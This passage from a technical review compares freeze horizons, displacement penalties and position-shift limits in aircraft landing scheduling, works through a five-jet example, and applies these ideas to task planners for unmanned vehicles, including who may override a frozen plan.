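SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), from the European programme to modernize air traffic control, covers trials of arrival managers that start work earlier in the flight. Aircraft followed more predictable paths with these systems, mainly in heavy traffic, which fits Pjaaten's description. But the trials combined an early, stable sequence with changes to how controllers guided the aircraft, so the improvement may not be due to stability alone. More predictable paths also do not necessarily mean a lower workload.

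SESAR Deployment Manager's *XMAN* describes a later project, finished in March 2022, that lets controllers sequence some flights up to 350 nautical miles from the airport. At 450 knots, that distance takes about 47 minutes, compared with 20 to 27 minutes for the earlier range. Starting earlier lets aircraft lose time by slowing down instead of circling near the airport. The software could start planning at 350 nautical miles and still adjust the sequence until the aircraft was much closer, so starting earlier doesn't require freezing the sequence earlier.

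### Charging a schedule for changes

Researchers who study landing schedules have also tried to limit change through the planner's objective. *Scheduling aircraft landings* (Beasley, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2000) covers the static problem of giving every aircraft a landing time within its permitted window while keeping aircraft safely apart. *Displacement problem and dynamically scheduling aircraft landings* (Beasley, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2004) deals with schedules that have to change as time passes.

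They define a displacement problem as a series of decisions, each explicitly linked to the one before. A displacement function quantifies that link. They tested the approach on landing problems with up to 500 aircraft and five runways.

In its simplest form, this is a switching cost applied to a schedule. The scheduler could minimize total delay plus a penalty for each aircraft that changes place in the order, or for each second that a planned landing time moves. A freeze horizon has the same effect as an unlimited penalty for changes inside the horizon and none outside it. A designer could instead raise the penalty gradually as an aircraft approaches, so that later changes need a larger benefit to justify them.

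A penalty for reordering is useful because it still allows changes to the landing order, which can save a lot of time. In Erzberger's figures, a large turboprop must land at least 170 seconds behind a heavy jet to avoid its turbulent wake, but a heavy jet can land 83 seconds behind a turboprop. Landing the turboprop first saves 87 seconds, almost enough time for another landing.

Other methods limit changes without penalizing them. Balakrishnan and Chandran, in *Scheduling Aircraft Landings under Constrained Position Shifting*, require each aircraft to land within a set number of places of its first-come, first-served position. Erzberger proposes letting an aircraft fall back no more than three to five places, because a scheduler that always chose the earliest available landing could make aircraft from one gate wait indefinitely.

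This kind of limit protects fairness better than stability. If the estimates for two aircraft keep changing by a few seconds, their first-come, first-served order may keep reversing, and the schedule could reverse with it every minute without breaking the limit.

In *Scheduling Aircraft Landings*, Veidal reschedules when an aircraft is early or late. Veidal tested three ways of handling early aircraft, and the best was to recalculate part of the schedule and fit the aircraft in.

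Much of this research concerns how quickly software can find a good schedule. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), for example, repeatedly update the routes and landing times of simulated aircraft within 50 nautical miles of Singapore's Changi Airport. These aircraft can accept a new command at every update, but in practice a controller would have to give each command to a pilot.

### Five aircraft and one late estimate

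A small example illustrates a possible downside of a freeze. Five large jets, A to E, are approaching one runway. With no other traffic, A could land at 0 seconds, B at 60, C at 120, D at 180 and E at 240. Erzberger's minimum gap between large jets is 89 seconds, rounded here to 90, so they are scheduled to land at 0, 90, 180, 270 and 360 seconds, for a total delay of 300 seconds.

B then turns out to be late. The table compares a 70-second delay, which keeps B from landing before 130 seconds, with a 140-second delay, which keeps it from landing before 200 seconds. The frozen schedule keeps A and B in the first two places. The free schedule orders all five aircraft by their new estimates.

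| Change in B's estimate | Schedule | Landing order | Total delay | Aircraft that changed place | Total movement of landing times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds later | First two places frozen | A, B, C, D, E | 390 seconds | 0 | 160 seconds |
| 70 seconds later | Free | A, C, B, D, E | 350 seconds | 2 | 240 seconds |
| 140 seconds later | First two places frozen | A, B, C, D, E | 600 seconds | 0 | 440 seconds |
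| 140 seconds later | Free | A, C, D, B, E | 280 seconds | 3 | 360 seconds |
| 140 seconds later | Free, with fewest changes of place | A, C, B, D, E | 280 seconds | 2 | 240 seconds |

With the smaller change, the freeze adds only 40 seconds of delay across the five aircraft and saves the controllers a swap. Even that delay may be avoidable, because B is 40 seconds behind its slot and could perhaps make up the time.

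With the larger change, the freeze adds 320 seconds of delay. Each further second that B is late delays B and the three aircraft behind it, so the added delay rises by 4 seconds. The frozen order also moves the landing times by more than either free schedule does. Someone who plans airport gates by landing time would find it the least stable of the three, although no aircraft has changed position in the landing order.

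The last two rows have the same total delay, but ordering strictly by estimated arrival moves one more aircraft. A displacement penalty would avoid this. If the penalty were 60 seconds for each aircraft that changed place, a swap would carry a penalty of 120 seconds. After the smaller change, the scheduler would keep the original order, because a swap would save only 40 seconds of delay. After the larger change, it would swap B and C, because that would save 320 seconds.

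A real freeze would cover more aircraft. At one landing every 90 seconds, about 13 aircraft land in 20 minutes, so one late aircraft could delay many more than three others if the controllers never changed the order.

### Applying a freeze to unmanned vehicles

The horizon used at airports is far too long for most of the missions described earlier. The fixed-interval OPS-USERS missions lasted 10 minutes, so a 20-minute horizon would have frozen the whole plan at the start. A designer would need to find out how long people take to act on the plan. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a change, 20 seconds to decide what to do and 15 seconds to warn a ground patrol, the freeze should last at least 45 seconds.

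Freezing might also help a vehicle operator less than it helps a controller. Controllers have to pass each change on to a pilot, but the OPS-USERS vehicles swapped tasks by themselves. A freeze would be most useful in OPS-USERS when someone relied on a particular vehicle being in a particular place. An operator could promise a patrol that a boat will watch a bridge for the next two minutes only if the freeze protected work already under way as well as tasks about to start.

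Arrival traffic is easier to predict than most of these missions. Controllers have flight plans for the aircraft they expect, the aircraft all need a runway, and trained people follow the same procedures. Even so, some flights take off from airports so close that they enter the plan late, and a supervisor usually reserves landing slots for them by hand.

A search team can't reserve a time and place for a target it doesn't know about, but it can leave one vehicle without frozen tasks. That vehicle could keep searching until a target appeared, as idle vehicles did in OPS-USERS, so holding it in reserve need not waste its time.

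A reserve won't always be close enough. Suppose an aircraft is 25 seconds from a frozen task, a 60-second survey, when a hostile target appears that will be out of sight in 40 seconds. The aircraft could reach the target in 20 seconds by turning now, but if it finishes the survey first, it will arrive at least 45 seconds too late. A strict freeze would lose the target even though the planner had found a way to reach it.

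### Who can override a frozen plan

Controllers can override the freeze in NASA's scheduler to reassign one aircraft or a group. Erzberger writes that they avoid this where possible because it generally increases their workload and creates complex control problems. European sites usually leave sequence changes to a supervisor, who also deals with runway closures and abandoned landings. The controller directing each aircraft remains responsible for its safety, and Hasevoets and Conroy say controllers may sometimes need to disregard the software's advice.

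A later version of NASA's scheduler has different rules for different events. After some events it can recalculate every landing time, including frozen ones, while after others it leaves the frozen times alone. A planner for unmanned vehicles could have similar rules:

| Event | Effect on frozen assignments |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is lost | Reassign its tasks at once and keep the others frozen where possible |
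| An urgent target appears that no uncommitted vehicle can reach in time | Ask the operator, showing which task would be delayed or dropped |
| The operator gives a direct order | Carry it out and report which frozen tasks it affects |
| New estimates make another allocation look slightly better | Make no change inside the freeze horizon |

The urgent target in the example above needs a further rule because the aircraft must turn within 20 seconds to reach it in time, and the operator may be busy or out of radio contact. The operator could decide before the mission which tasks a vehicle may abandon without permission. For example, a vehicle might be allowed to abandon a routine survey but not the protection of a patrol. The vehicles would need to store these rules on board.

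The software could also override the freeze when keeping the frozen plan would cause a large loss. In the landing example, if the threshold were 120 seconds of extra delay, the software would keep the order after the smaller change and reopen it after the larger one. It should first check that the estimate is reliable, or a single bad reading could undo the freeze. After changing the plan, the software should freeze the new assignments immediately so that the next replan can't reverse them a second later.

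Designers could use a record of overrides to adjust the freeze horizon. If most overrides involve new targets, the team may need a shorter freeze or more vehicles in reserve. If operators are mainly correcting poor assignments, the planner needs improving, and a shorter freeze would only give it more time to revise them.
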